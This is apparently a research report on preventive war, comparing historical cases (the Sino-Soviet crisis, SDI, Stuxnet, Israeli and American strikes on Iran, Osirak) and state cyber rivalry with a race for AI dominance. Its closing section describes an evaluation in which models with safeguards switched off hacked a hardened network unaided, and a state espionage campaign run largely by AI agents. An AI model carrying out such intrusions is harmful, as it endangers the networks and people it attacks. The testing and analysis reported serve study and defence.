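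Soviet leaders wanted negotiations over the border, and their threats to prevent China's rise helped them get some. But the threats also came close to causing something worse, because they gave China a reason to consider firing first. After American officials told the press that Moscow was sounding out foreign governments about an attack, China's leaders began to expect one at any moment. When no attack came on their national holiday, 1 October, they took the delay as a sign that it was still coming. Later that month they scattered from Beijing, fearing that the plane bringing Soviet negotiators might carry nuclear weapons. On 18 October Defence Minister Lin Biao, without first getting Mao's approval, ordered China's nuclear forces to prepare for launch.

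### The Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced a research programme to build defences against nuclear missiles. It became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars". The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, called it a bid to disarm the Soviet Union. Even a limited shield could be dangerous, because if the United States struck first and destroyed most of the Soviet missiles, the shield might stop the few that remained. Soviet leaders also believed that the new American missiles arriving in Europe, which could hit Soviet targets at very short notice, were part of the same effort.

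This case comes closest to the fear that AI could disarm a nuclear power. *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (Podvig, 2017) examines documents that show a more relaxed Soviet government than the public statements suggest. The documents come largely from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's leadership on the defence industry. A government commission chaired by the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that even prototypes of laser and similar weapons were unlikely before about 2000. The commission could draw on the Soviet Union's disappointing experience with such weapons.

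The Soviet Union responded first with diplomacy. In August 1983 it proposed a treaty banning weapons in space and stopped testing its anti-satellite weapons, though Podvig traces both steps to earlier policy. In July 1985 it approved two large research programmes on missile defence and space weapons. These were meant to provide the technical basis for a Soviet defence system by 1995, in case one proved necessary, but included no commitment to deploy it. Many of the projects dated from the 1970s. Defence officials had used the American programme to win support for work they already wanted to do, so the response was larger than Soviet alarm alone would explain.

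In time the Soviet Union found that it could improve its missiles and develop weapons to destroy satellites instead of copying the American programme. In 1986 it offered deep cuts in offensive weapons, but withdrew the offer when the United States refused to limit missile defence. The next year it dropped its objections and signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles.

Soviet leaders therefore had good reason to wait. They doubted that the shield would work, had years to prepare for it, and would have started a nuclear war by attacking. The KGB was also watching for signs of a surprise American attack, and some historians believe that a NATO exercise in November 1983 caused real alarm in Moscow. That alarm might have led to preemption, but it was about an imminent strike and had little to do with defences that did not yet exist. Nobody knows what Andropov would have done if the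 Velikhov commission had told him that the shield would be working within a year.

### What sets AI apart from the six cases

The six cases are few, and they are not a fair sample. Historians study them because leaders fought or talked seriously about fighting, but many other shifts in power passed without anyone proposing an attack. The records are also uneven. American archives contain memos, drafts and evidence of quarrels, while historians of the Soviet debate of 1969 still depend heavily on memoirs.

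Restraint looks wiser in hindsight than it could have looked at the time. Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack on China's nuclear sites would undoubtedly have done far more harm than good. But they wrote knowing that China behaved cautiously once it had the bomb, which Kennedy could not have known.

The two governments that went to war expected to lose their place among the great powers within a few years, and neither they nor their enemies had nuclear weapons. In the other four cases, at least one side had nuclear weapons, and the state considering an attack did not expect to fall under its rival's power soon. The cases can't show which difference prevented war. A nuclear-armed state that feared permanent subordination through AI would share the fear Japan's leaders felt in 1941, but would also face the dangers that restrained Soviet and American leaders.

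These governments also did not expect a rival's advantage to compound within months. Neither Russia's railways nor China's first bomb could speed up its own further development. An AI system that could do so would give rivals a stronger reason to interfere early. It would also change leaders' personal incentives. Levy observes that leaders who start a preventive war face the consequences themselves, while those who wait can leave the consequences of waiting to their successors. If the shift were only months away, a leader who waited would still be in office when it came.

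The lesser measures that made restraint bearable also took time. The United States needed about three years to rearm after 1949, and the Soviet Union thought it had until the end of the century to find an answer to SDI. Analysis was slow too. Robert Johnson finished his study of an attack on China fifteen months after Bundy relayed Kennedy's wish to be ready for action. A government that expected a breakthrough within months would have to decide before such a study was finished.

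## Attacks on nuclear programmes: from covert sabotage to open strikes

American leaders in 1964 and Soviet leaders in 1969 considered bombing a rival's nuclear sites and decided against it. Israel has bombed nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran, and the United States joined the attacks on Iran. The strikes on Iran followed more than seventeen years of covert sabotage, so the Iranian case is the fullest record of limited interference giving way to open force.

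### Stuxnet at Natanz

Iran enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas in centrifuges, which raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3–5%, while a bomb normally needs about 90%. Iran's main plant, at Natanz, is underground, and its control computers had no connection to the internet. Stuxnet, malicious software that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, probably reached those computers on a removable drive.

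An early version of Stuxnet was apparently active by late 2007, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013). It secretly closed valves in six of the 18 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges, in one section of the plant. A later version drove the centrifuge motors for 15 minutes towards a speed at which the aluminium rotors would fly apart. About 27 days later it slowed them sharply for 50 minutes and then restored the normal speed. It also switched off the warnings to the operators.

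Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, used inspection reports from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to estimate the damage. The number of centrifuges at Natanz peaked at 8,692 in November 2009, and Iran replaced about 1,000 of them around the turn of the year. Up to 10% of Iran's centrifuges normally broke each year, but this was more than a normal year's breakages in a few months. In the worst-hit section, 12 of 18 cascades were enriching uranium in June 2009 and only six in November. A manufacturing fault might explain some of this, since Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used the motor controllers that Stuxnet was designed to attack.

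Over the same winter, however, Natanz began producing low-enriched uranium significantly faster and kept up the higher rate. A follow-up report from the same institute, quoted in Iran Times, called the attack's effect significant, partly because Iran shut down many cascades for months to limit the damage. But it found that Stuxnet had not delayed the build-up of low-enriched uranium. According to the Cato Institute, that stockpile grew from 839 kg in 2008 to 8,271 kg in 2013.

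Barzashka (2013) argued in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* that Stuxnet may have helped Iran. She accepted that enrichment might have grown faster without the attack, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?* reports. But she argued that the attack made Iran guard its plants more carefully, while the outside world relaxed because it thought the programme had suffered a major setback. The Christian Science Monitor's *The troubling Stuxnet effect* argues instead that the delay gave diplomats time to reach the 2015 nuclear agreement.

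Stuxnet may have delayed Iran's nuclear programme somewhat, but the 2015 nuclear agreement had a much larger effect. Under it, Iran removed about two thirds of its roughly 19,000 centrifuges and shipped nearly all its enriched uranium abroad. A state that relied on sabotage alone to stop a rival's rise would need many successes on the scale of Stuxnet, each against a better-prepared target.

### Killings, explosions and higher enrichment

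Between 2010 and 2012 assassins killed four Iranian scientists linked to the nuclear programme, and Iran blamed Israel. In November 2020 a remote-controlled gun killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Israel considered the head of Iran's past work on a bomb. The effect of such killings is even harder to measure than Stuxnet's, because inspectors cannot count lost expertise.

President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the 2015 nuclear agreement in May 2018, and a year later Iran gradually began to breach its limits. Saboteurs also returned to Natanz. In July 2020 an explosion and fire destroyed about three quarters of a new centrifuge assembly plant there, as Zetter recounts in *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*. In April 2021 blasts cut the power to the enrichment halls. The nuclear analyst David Albright thought the saboteurs wanted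 to wreck the centrifuges themselves, because Iran could easily restore the power.

Iran answered each of these attacks by making its programme harder to stop:

- Two months after the fire of July 2020, it announced that it would build a replacement hall inside a mountain near Natanz. Foreign analysts call the site Pickaxe Mountain.
- Days after Fakhrizadeh's death, its parliament passed a law requiring enrichment to 20% and threatening to restrict inspections. Iran stopped allowing many kinds of inspection in February 2021.
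- Two days after the blasts of April 2021, it announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%, which is most of the way to weapons grade.

Sabotage was not the only cause. Iran was also under heavy American sanctions, and in April 2021 it was negotiating a return to the agreement, so it had reason to strengthen its bargaining position. But the timing makes it hard to believe that the attacks had no influence. In theory, limited sabotage prevents war by shrinking the coming shift in power, but in Iran it also gave hardliners an argument for speeding up that shift.

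Diplomatic pressure could have the same result. In November 2024 the IAEA's board censured Iran for failing to cooperate, and the head of Iran's atomic agency responded by ordering a "substantial number of advanced centrifuges" into operation, according to The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board Censures Iran Over Nuclear Program*. Iran then had about 182 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) estimates that this stock had reached 440.9 kg by 13 June 2025, and that Iran had more than 20,000 centrifuges installed. The IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, warned that this much uranium could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

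### The strikes of 2025 and the war of 2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. Iran told the agency the same day that it intended to set up another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that day.

The campaign lasted until 24 June. Israel killed senior commanders and more than ten nuclear scientists, and on 22 June American aircraft attacked three nuclear sites. The IAEA judged from satellite images that the bombs had destroyed the above-ground part of the Natanz pilot plant and had hit the underground halls. It expected very significant damage at Fordow, a plant deep inside a mountain. Iran fired missiles at Israeli cities throughout the campaign and at an American air base in Qatar on 23 June, then accepted a ceasefire.

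The attackers wrecked the known plants, but the inspectors lost track of the uranium. On the first day, Iran's foreign minister had written to Grossi that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear materials. In July Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. Iran and the agency agreed in September on how inspections could resume, but Iran cancelled the deal on 20 November, after the board passed another critical resolution. Some centrifuges probably survived too, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, possibly at the Isfahan plant that no inspector had seen.

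American and Iranian negotiators met in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, with Grossi attending as an adviser. On 27 February the IAEA described the negotiations as "ongoing", according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the opening strikes killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran launched missiles and drones at American allies in the region and blocked the Strait of Hormuz, which caused a worldwide fuel crisis.

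A ceasefire began in April, and in June the two governments signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war. Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported Grossi's announcement that inspections would go ahead. Fighting resumed in July. By 13 November, the inspectors had still not returned to any of the sites bombed in 2025 and did not know where the Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

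Three days later an Iranian deputy foreign minister said they would stay out until the war had ended for good. A former adviser to the supreme leader suggested that Iran might enrich uranium to 90% for propulsion systems. Stephen N R's *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* notes that this was not an official decision and that nobody has verified any move towards a weapon since the inspections stopped. Later in November Trump named Pickaxe Mountain as the target if the United States struck again, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pickaxe Mountain will be target if US strikes Iran again*. Iran had chosen the mountain as the replacement site for a workshop that saboteurs burned down six years earlier, in 2020. In early December talks had stalled and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026).

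### Why the attacks came when they did

There are four competing explanations for the attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026: Iran was close to a bomb, sabotage had failed, Iran's defences were weak, or political conditions had created an opportunity. The attacks are easier to explain when compared with 2012. That year, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, publicly set a limit on Iranian enrichment and considered an attack but did not order one.

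| | 2012, no attack | June 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearness to a bomb | Enrichment up to 20% | 440.9 kg at 60%, plants running | Main plants wrecked, location of the uranium unknown |
| Record of sabotage | Stuxnet recent, effect unclear | Programme larger than ever | Overtaken by open force |
| Iran's defences and allies | Mostly intact | Badly weakened | Weaker still |
| American government | Opposed to an Israeli attack | Tolerated it, then joined | Attacked jointly with Israel |

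Iran's nearness to a bomb explains the June 2025 attack fairly well. Its stock of 60% enriched uranium had more than doubled in about seven months, and Israel said it had evidence of work on a weapon. But Iran had held roughly enough of this uranium for one bomb since 2022, and in March 2025 American intelligence officials said publicly that they did not think Iran was building one. Nearness is a poor explanation for the February 2026 attack, because Iran's known enrichment capacity was lower than it had been for many years and Grossi had said that Iran was not actively enriching. American and Israeli leaders may have feared activity they could no longer see, since Grossi had reported movement near the stockpile, but by then they also aimed to overthrow the government.

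The failure of sabotage helps to explain why Israel came to want an open attack, but not why it acted in 2025. Iran's programme had more than recovered from Stuxnet by 2013, and by 2021 it was clear that explosions would not stop it either. Fordow also lay too deep for Israeli bombs, so Israel had no better option for years, even as sabotage failed. Only the United States had a conventional bomb with a good chance of reaching the site.

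Iran's weakness explains the timing much better. In 2012 an Israeli attack would have risked a barrage of rockets from Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon. In the autumn of 2024 Israel killed Hezbollah's leader and destroyed much of its arsenal, and in October Israeli aircraft knocked out many of Iran's long-range air defences. Syria's pro-Iranian government fell in December. Iran could eventually recover some of these losses, which gave Israel a reason to hurry. By February 2026 Iran was weaker still. Its currency had collapsed, and its security forces had just killed thousands of protesters.

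American politics mattered at least as much. In 2025 Trump gave Iran sixty days to make a deal, and Israel attacked when the deadline passed, although another round of talks was due two days later. In early 2026 Netanyahu pressed Trump to join Israel in striking Iran's leaders. The Israeli and American records of these decisions remain closed, so any ranking of the causes is provisional. Most plausibly, Iran's nearness to a bomb and the failure of sabotage gave Israel its motive, while Iranian weakness and American support determined when it acted.

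The limit on open force between Israel and Iran had also broken down before June 2025, over a different dispute. For decades the two had fought through sabotage, killings and allied militias without openly attacking each other's territory. In April 2024 Israel bombed an Iranian consular building in Damascus, and Iran fired more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel in its first direct attack on the country. Israel replied with a small strike inside Iran. By the time Israel bombed Natanz, its leaders had some idea of how Iran would retaliate and how well their defences would cope. Israel had taken many years to attack the nuclear sites openly, but a second open attack followed only eight months after the first.

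### Osirak and the Syrian reactor

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that was not yet operating. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. The raid was a complete military success, and for years many people cited it as proof that preventive strikes work.

The evidence from Iraq is less encouraging. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, drawing on interviews with Iraqi scientists, argued in 2011 that Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to build a bomb before the raid but had no dedicated weapons programme. Saddam Hussein ordered one afterwards, and by common estimates its staff grew from about 400 to about 7,000 within a decade. It enriched uranium at secret sites, and inspectors discovered its scale only after the 1991 war, when Iraq was perhaps a few years from a weapon. Captured records show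 that Saddam had talked in the late 1970s about wanting a bomb, so he might have started a programme anyway. The raid closed off one route to a bomb, but it also pushed the work out of sight and gave Saddam a stronger reason to fund it.

The attack on Syria's reactor in September 2007 turned out better for Israel. Syria did not retaliate and never rebuilt. Israel did not publicly acknowledge the raid until 2018, and Syria denied that the building had been a reactor, so President Bashar al-Assad could let the matter drop without openly backing down. Syria was also poorer than Iraq had been, depended on North Korean help, and fell into civil war in 2011.

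Neither raid started a war, but both targets were weak. Silence like Israel's and Syria's would be harder to arrange after an attack on an American or Chinese data centre, because customers would lose service at once and commercial satellites would photograph the damage.

### What the statistical studies add

According to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, countries have targeted nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons more than a dozen times since 1941. Most of these attacks, such as Iraq's repeated bombing of Iran's Bushehr reactor in the 1980s, took place during wars that had already begun.

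Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, assembled data on every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a country attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found both more likely if the two countries had fought violently before, if the country with the programme was highly autocratic, and if their foreign policy interests diverged. The coefficient for past violent conflict is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006, and does not translate directly into a percentage. Another team reproduced this result in 2020 from the original data and code. Chance is an unlikely explanation because the coefficient is almost three times its standard error, but the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction, with a plausible range of about 0.9 to 4.8.

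More surprisingly, Fuhrmann and Kreps find that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor fear of international condemnation seems to deter attackers. They conclude that states will accept serious consequences if they feel threatened enough. This fits poorly with the American and Soviet debates over China, in which fear of retaliation came up repeatedly, and with Israel's decision to wait until Hezbollah was weak. Fear of retaliation may affect when a state attacks more than whether it ever does. Few of the targets in the data could have retaliated with nuclear weapons, so the result is a poor guide to the case where retaliation would be worst.

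*Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (Bell and Johnson, 2015) tested the broader theory that expected shifts in power cause war. Most earlier tests used changes that had already happened, although leaders act on changes they expect. Bell and Johnson instead built a statistical model to predict each state's future power. They found that as a state's expected future chance of winning a war rises, another state becomes more likely to start a war against it. This supports the basic prediction of Fearon's model. But a statistical model relies on past trends, so it probably misses sudden jumps in power, a weakness Levy found in standard measures.

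In Fearon's formula, the size of the power shift that triggers an attack does not depend on the starting balance between the two states. Schub, in *Unfair Fights*, changed this by assuming that a war against a weak state costs less than one against a strong state, and that leaders dislike gambling on an uncertain outcome. A dominant state then has reason to attack over a much smaller shift. In the earlier worked example, a state with an even chance of winning and a war cost of 2 attacked if its chance was about to fall by 8 percentage points. If it starts with a 90% chance and a war cost of 0.5, a fall of less than 2 points is enough.

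Schub tested the idea on 113 cases of rivals with nuclear programmes and 16 shifts in capability among major powers. Moving from a fairly even pair (Egypt and Iraq between 1976 and 2002) to a very uneven one (the United States and Iraq between 1987 and 2000) raised the probability of preventive conflict by an average of 21 percentage points, from a baseline of 16%. Israel, the United States and Iran fit this pattern well.

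Schub draws a hopeful lesson for the United States and China, since states of nearly equal power should fight only over a large shift in that balance. The lesson is less comforting for AI, because a state would expect a rival's decisive advantage to bring a large shift. In Schub's cases of unequal power, a strong state attacks a weak one that is catching up, whereas most writers on AI worry that the weaker, lagging state will attack. His results therefore bear more directly on the possibility that the leading state would strike to keep its rivals from developing AGI too.

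### From enrichment plants to data centres

Iraq, Syria and Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, so Israeli and American leaders did not have to weigh the loss of a city. This is the most important difference between these cases and an AI rivalry between the United States and China. Even so, Iran did considerable harm. By November 2026 the United States had spent an estimated $48.3 billion on the war, and the economic damage had contributed to a heavy defeat for Trump's party in the congressional elections. If leaders can misjudge the consequences of attacking a much weaker state this badly, they might also misjudge those of a supposedly limited strike on a nuclear-armed one. But China and the United States both know that the other could retaliate on a far larger scale than anything in the Iranian war.

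Iran's plants were also few and fixed. Attackers had three main enrichment halls to destroy, two at Natanz and one at Fordow, and knew of no comparably important machines elsewhere. Large AI data centres are just as immobile and easier to see, but a leading AI power has many of them, often in ordinary commercial use, and some are in other countries. Iran's most valuable asset in June 2025 was probably its 60% enriched uranium, which a few trucks could carry, and the attackers lost track of it. Most of what an AI project has achieved is also easier to save than a centrifuge, because engineers can copy a finished model on to a set of drives and keep it in several places. A successful strike on data centres would slow work on the next model and limit how widely the leader could use the present one, but would be unlikely to destroy that model.

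The third difference is inspection. Before the bombing, the IAEA had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% that it estimated Iran held, and its inspectors had been inside Fordow three days earlier. No inspector has comparable access to the leading AI laboratories. A lagging state would therefore be unsure from the start how much its rival had and where it was, which is roughly the position Iran's rivals were in only after they attacked.

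*When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, by Debs and Monteiro, argues that full openness should prevent attack. Iran's case only partly fits this argument. Iran enriched uranium to 60% in full view of inspectors and stopped short of weapons grade, which is about 90%, apparently expecting its rivals to tolerate anything below that level, but Israel attacked anyway. Everyone could see the quantities, but Iran could not be sure how much Israel would tolerate, and Israel could not be sure what Iran intended to do next. An AI leader that opened its laboratories to a rival's inspectors would face the same difficulty, and AI has no recognised danger threshold comparable to 90% enrichment.

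Some of what happened in Iran depends less on the target's weakness. Years of covert interference led Iran to build deeper underground, admit fewer inspectors and enrich uranium further, and an AI power could respond similarly to ruined training runs. Both attacks on Iran came during negotiations, which gives any state in a similar position reason to doubt that talks will protect it. Israel attacked when Iran was weak and Israel's ally was willing, without waiting for proof that a bomb was imminent. A lagging AI power would seldom get such an opening against a nuclear-armed leader, but if a war elsewhere or a political crisis in the leader's capital created one, the lagging power might act well before superintelligence was close.

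## What rivals have done to each other in cyberspace and in AI

Israel and Iran kept to covert attacks on each other for decades, then began attacking openly. The United States and China hack each other almost constantly but have so far kept to their unwritten limits. Their conduct online, and that of other hostile states, is the main evidence that rivals can interfere with each other for years and still observe such limits.

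### The incident record

The political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness have counted hacking operations between rival states for more than a decade. Version 2.0 of their Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset contains 433 operations from 2000 to 2020. In the Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*, they and three colleagues report that 61% were espionage, 28% were simple disruptions, and 10.7% did more serious harm to the target's systems. The team rated severity from 1, for probing a network, to 10, for mass death. A few operations reached 5 or 6, and none went higher.

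Victims very rarely made concessions. They did so after 4.5% of the 266 operations in the previous version of the dataset and 2.8% of the 433 in this one. Both figures work out at about 12 operations, so the 167 added operations seem to have won almost nothing. Spies usually want information rather than concessions, but even if all 12 concessions followed operations other than espionage, only about 7% of those operations succeeded. This is discouraging for the proposal to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, since such a threat is meant to change a government's mind.

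Other researchers have counted far more incidents. Heidelberg University's *Heidelberg Cyber Conflict Dataset (HD-CY.CON)* has 1,265 from 2000 to 2019, and EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents V.1.2* (2024) has 2,889 up to May 2024. The totals differ partly because Valeriano and Maness leave out criminals and other non-state attackers, so comparing them doesn't show how fast hacking has grown. In *Expanding the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset (DCID)* (2023), Maness, Valeriano and colleagues conclude that people tend to exaggerate the use of cyber operations.

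All these counts rely on public information. Secret sabotage of a rival's research might never appear in them, especially if the victim mistook the damage for an accident. Mass death or the collapse of a national power grid would be much harder to hide. The counts are therefore more reliable as evidence that no catastrophic attacks have occurred than as a measure of the exact share of incidents that were espionage.

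Military retaliation for hacking is very rare. In the two best-known cases, an American drone killed an Islamic State hacker in 2015, and Israel bombed a building in Gaza in 2019 that it said housed Hamas's hackers. Both governments were already fighting the groups they hit. States have usually responded to hacking by other states with indictments, sanctions or expulsions. When Iranian hackers damaged Albanian government systems in 2022, Albania considered invoking NATO's mutual defence clause but expelled Iran's diplomats instead.

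Governments have also used hacking to avoid violence. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off air strikes and the United States carried out a cyberattack instead. In *Prescribing a New Paradigm for Cyber Competition*, Perkovich (2022) writes that even states that want to overturn the existing order usually prefer hacking to violence if it will serve their purpose, because violence is much more likely to provoke a violent and damaging reply.

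### Three explanations for the calm

Rivals could have stayed below the level of armed attack for quite different reasons, and these lead to different predictions about AI.

| Explanation | Why hacking has not led to war | What to expect if one side nears a decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit agreement | Each side holds back so that the other will too | Some restraint, while both still value it |
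| Weakness | Hacking seldom does enough harm to win much or to justify a military reply | More dangerous attacks once hacking becomes more powerful |
| Low stakes | No state has had enough to lose to risk a wider conflict | Restraint fails when a state fears losing everything |

Tacit agreement is the only explanation for past restraint in cyberspace that gives any reason to expect restraint when one side nears a decisive advantage, and the agreement would weaken as the rivals expected to deal with each other for less time. If they have held back because hacking was too weak or the stakes were too low, the past twenty-five years are little guide to what a frightened government would do.

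The war in Ukraine is good evidence that cyber operations are weak. Russian hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems in the first hours of the full-scale invasion in February 2022, but Perkovich wrote six months later that cyber operations did not appear to have been decisive against either side's forces, economy or morale. Russia and Ukraine were already at war and had no peacetime limit left to protect, so tacit agreement can't explain why hacking achieved so little.

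The possibility that low stakes explain the restraint is harder to test, because the stakes have been low in nearly every case. Great powers have avoided direct attacks of any kind on each other, and hacking may have stayed mild only because the rest of their relations did. To tell whether restraint came from agreement or low stakes, one would need a case in which a state had a powerful cyber weapon, faced a disaster it could prevent by using it, and still held back, but the public record has no clear example.

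### The case against a stable equilibrium

Since 2018, United States Cyber Command has followed a strategy, called persistent engagement, of continually disrupting rivals' hacking instead of waiting to be attacked. Its supporters draw on the theory of agreed competition and expect repeated contact to show each side what the other will accept. In *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, Healey and Snyder (2026) accept that the strategy may disrupt some operations but doubt that it will produce stable limits.

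Healey and Snyder call a system stable if a disturbance sets off a reaction that restores the balance, as a thermostat does. An empire may stop expanding because each more distant conquest costs more to hold. An arms race may settle down if a dollar spent on defence more than cancels a dollar spent on attack. They see nothing in cyberspace that works this way. Rivals are used to easy gains at little risk, and all regard attack as a vital tool.

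They also doubt that hackers can teach each other rules through tit-for-tat, or answering each move in kind. Tit-for-tat did well in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but both players in those games knew what counted as cooperation. Governments tend to see their own moves as acceptable and the other side's as treacherous. American intelligence agencies believed that Vladimir Putin interfered in the 2016 presidential election partly because he blamed the United States for the Panama Papers leak and the Olympic doping scandal. Washington saw the interference as an unprovoked attack. A government can also send contradictory signals. The American military might let ordinary espionage pass while the Justice Department indicts the hackers who carried it out.

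Healey and Snyder's most useful distinction for AI is between two kinds of limited competition. In balanced competition, neither side seeks or expects supremacy, and each holds back because it expects to lose more than it would gain by escalating. Such restraint may not need an agreement. In competition for dominance, each side still fears escalation but hopes to shift the balance decisively in its favour. Giving in would then mean a severe loss, so both sides are likely to take growing risks before either gives in. Rules would be more valuable than in balanced competition, but also harder to agree on. A race for lasting supremacy in AI is a competition for dominance, whereas Healey and Snyder think the theory behind persistent engagement leans towards balanced competition.

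Healey and Snyder say success should bring fewer or milder attacks by states, but that after eight years there has been no obvious reduction and the consequences keep getting worse. A steady stream of intrusions doesn't refute the theory of agreed competition, though, because the theory predicts constant hacking below the level of armed attack. Healey and Snyder argue more convincingly that, after a serious breach, nothing would reliably bring the rivals back within their old limits.

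They find one of the steepest drops in hostile activity elsewhere. Former American officials and the security company FireEye say China greatly reduced its theft of commercial secrets after President Obama's government pressed Beijing over it for years. Miller and Pollard stressed that theft continued for years after Xi's 2015 promise. Both accounts can be true if theft fell sharply and later recovered. Either way, the improvement followed open political pressure and a spoken promise. Perkovich, who is more sympathetic to the theory, also concludes that tacit bargaining is too ambiguous to rely on alone.

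### Volt Typhoon

In 2023, Microsoft gave the name Volt Typhoon to a group of hackers who had broken into American infrastructure. American officials say the Chinese government backs them, which China denies. According to Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*, officials believe the hackers have spent years infiltrating communications, energy, transport and water systems so they can disrupt them in a future conflict, including one over Taiwan. Security specialists call this pre-positioning.

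China's intrusions into American systems are a good test of whether rivals learn each other's limits through contact. The United States made its objection clear through detailed public warnings, and in early 2024 it announced that the FBI had removed the intruders' malicious software from hundreds of hijacked routers. If persistent contact produced shared limits, China should have withdrawn or the two governments should have reached some understanding about which systems were off limits. But in 2026 American officials were still describing the intrusions as a current danger.

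The hackers have apparently not used this access to cause a major failure, so there may still be a limit on sabotage, though not on preparing for it. The weakness of cyberattacks is a poor explanation for this restraint, because China would hardly spend years acquiring access to power and water systems if it thought disrupting them would make no difference. Tacit agreement and low stakes both remain possible explanations, but low stakes fits better. The access appears to be meant for disrupting a rival's infrastructure during a war over Taiwan, which suggests that China expects to break the peacetime limit once the stakes are high enough.

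China may also be using the intrusions as a deterrent. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had indirectly linked them to American support for Taiwan at a closed meeting in Geneva the previous December. The Americans present took this as a warning. Such a threat depends on the other side knowing about the access, but a defender who knows about it can try to remove it.

The United States probably does something similar. Healey and Snyder list American military access to critical Chinese infrastructure as an activity China might regard as a breach. Perkovich says the Russian, Iranian and Chinese officials and experts he has spoken to typically assume the United States is better than they are at spying and sabotage.

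AI data centres need enormous amounts of electricity, so a government with access to a rival's power grid can also interfere with the rival's AI programme. A lagging government that already had this access could act within days of deciding to. This option would be more powerful than corrupting a training run and less violent than a missile strike, and the government would not have crossed any recognised line to get it. But cutting the power to a large data centre could also black out homes and hospitals, and the victim might well treat that as an armed attack.

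### How AI changes the weakness of cyber operations

If hacking has stayed limited because attackers lacked the ability to do more, AI could remove that limit even if neither side neared a decisive advantage. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, a paper for RAND, Sulmeyer (2026) identifies three obstacles that have kept cyber operations from having broad and lasting effects: attackers can't confidently predict what their operations will do, they have to work within complex rules on secrecy, and they struggle to assemble enough experts for sophisticated attacks on a large scale. Sulmeyer thinks the shortage of experts has mattered most and that AI will relieve it, mainly through agents (systems that pursue goals with some independence).

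Recent tests support this part of the argument. The British AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers attacks on a simulated company network whose designers had hardened it and left no deliberate way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. Its quickest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all 11 attempts it completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

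These models had advantages that an attacker might lack. The institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and an error in the setup gave them a head start. A national laboratory with its own security team would be harder to break into. But a government with its own models could also run them without safeguards and make many more than 12 attempts.

In November 2025 the same institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded even that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The revision raised the implied yearly growth from almost threefold to almost sixfold.

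Some researchers now write about highly autonomous cyber-capable agents, AI systems that could attack well-defended networks for weeks or months without constant supervision. Less capable agents are already in use. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign, probably by Chinese state hackers, in which AI agents did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work against about 30 targets. According to an article in Just Security, AI systems are nearing the point where hacking turns from opportunistic attacks into sustained campaigns with strategic effects. The article's example is the 2015 breach of the Office of Personnel Management, in which Chinese intelligence spent months copying the security clearance files of millions of American government employees and contractors.

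AI helps less with Sulmeyer's other two obstacles. An agent can find a way into a network without knowing what will happen if it shuts something down. Stuxnet's designers had to understand Iran's centrifuges as well as its computers. Similarly, someone trying to spoil a rival's training run unnoticed would need to know how the rival's engineers test their models. Better software also can't remove secrecy rules, which are a matter of law and bureaucracy.

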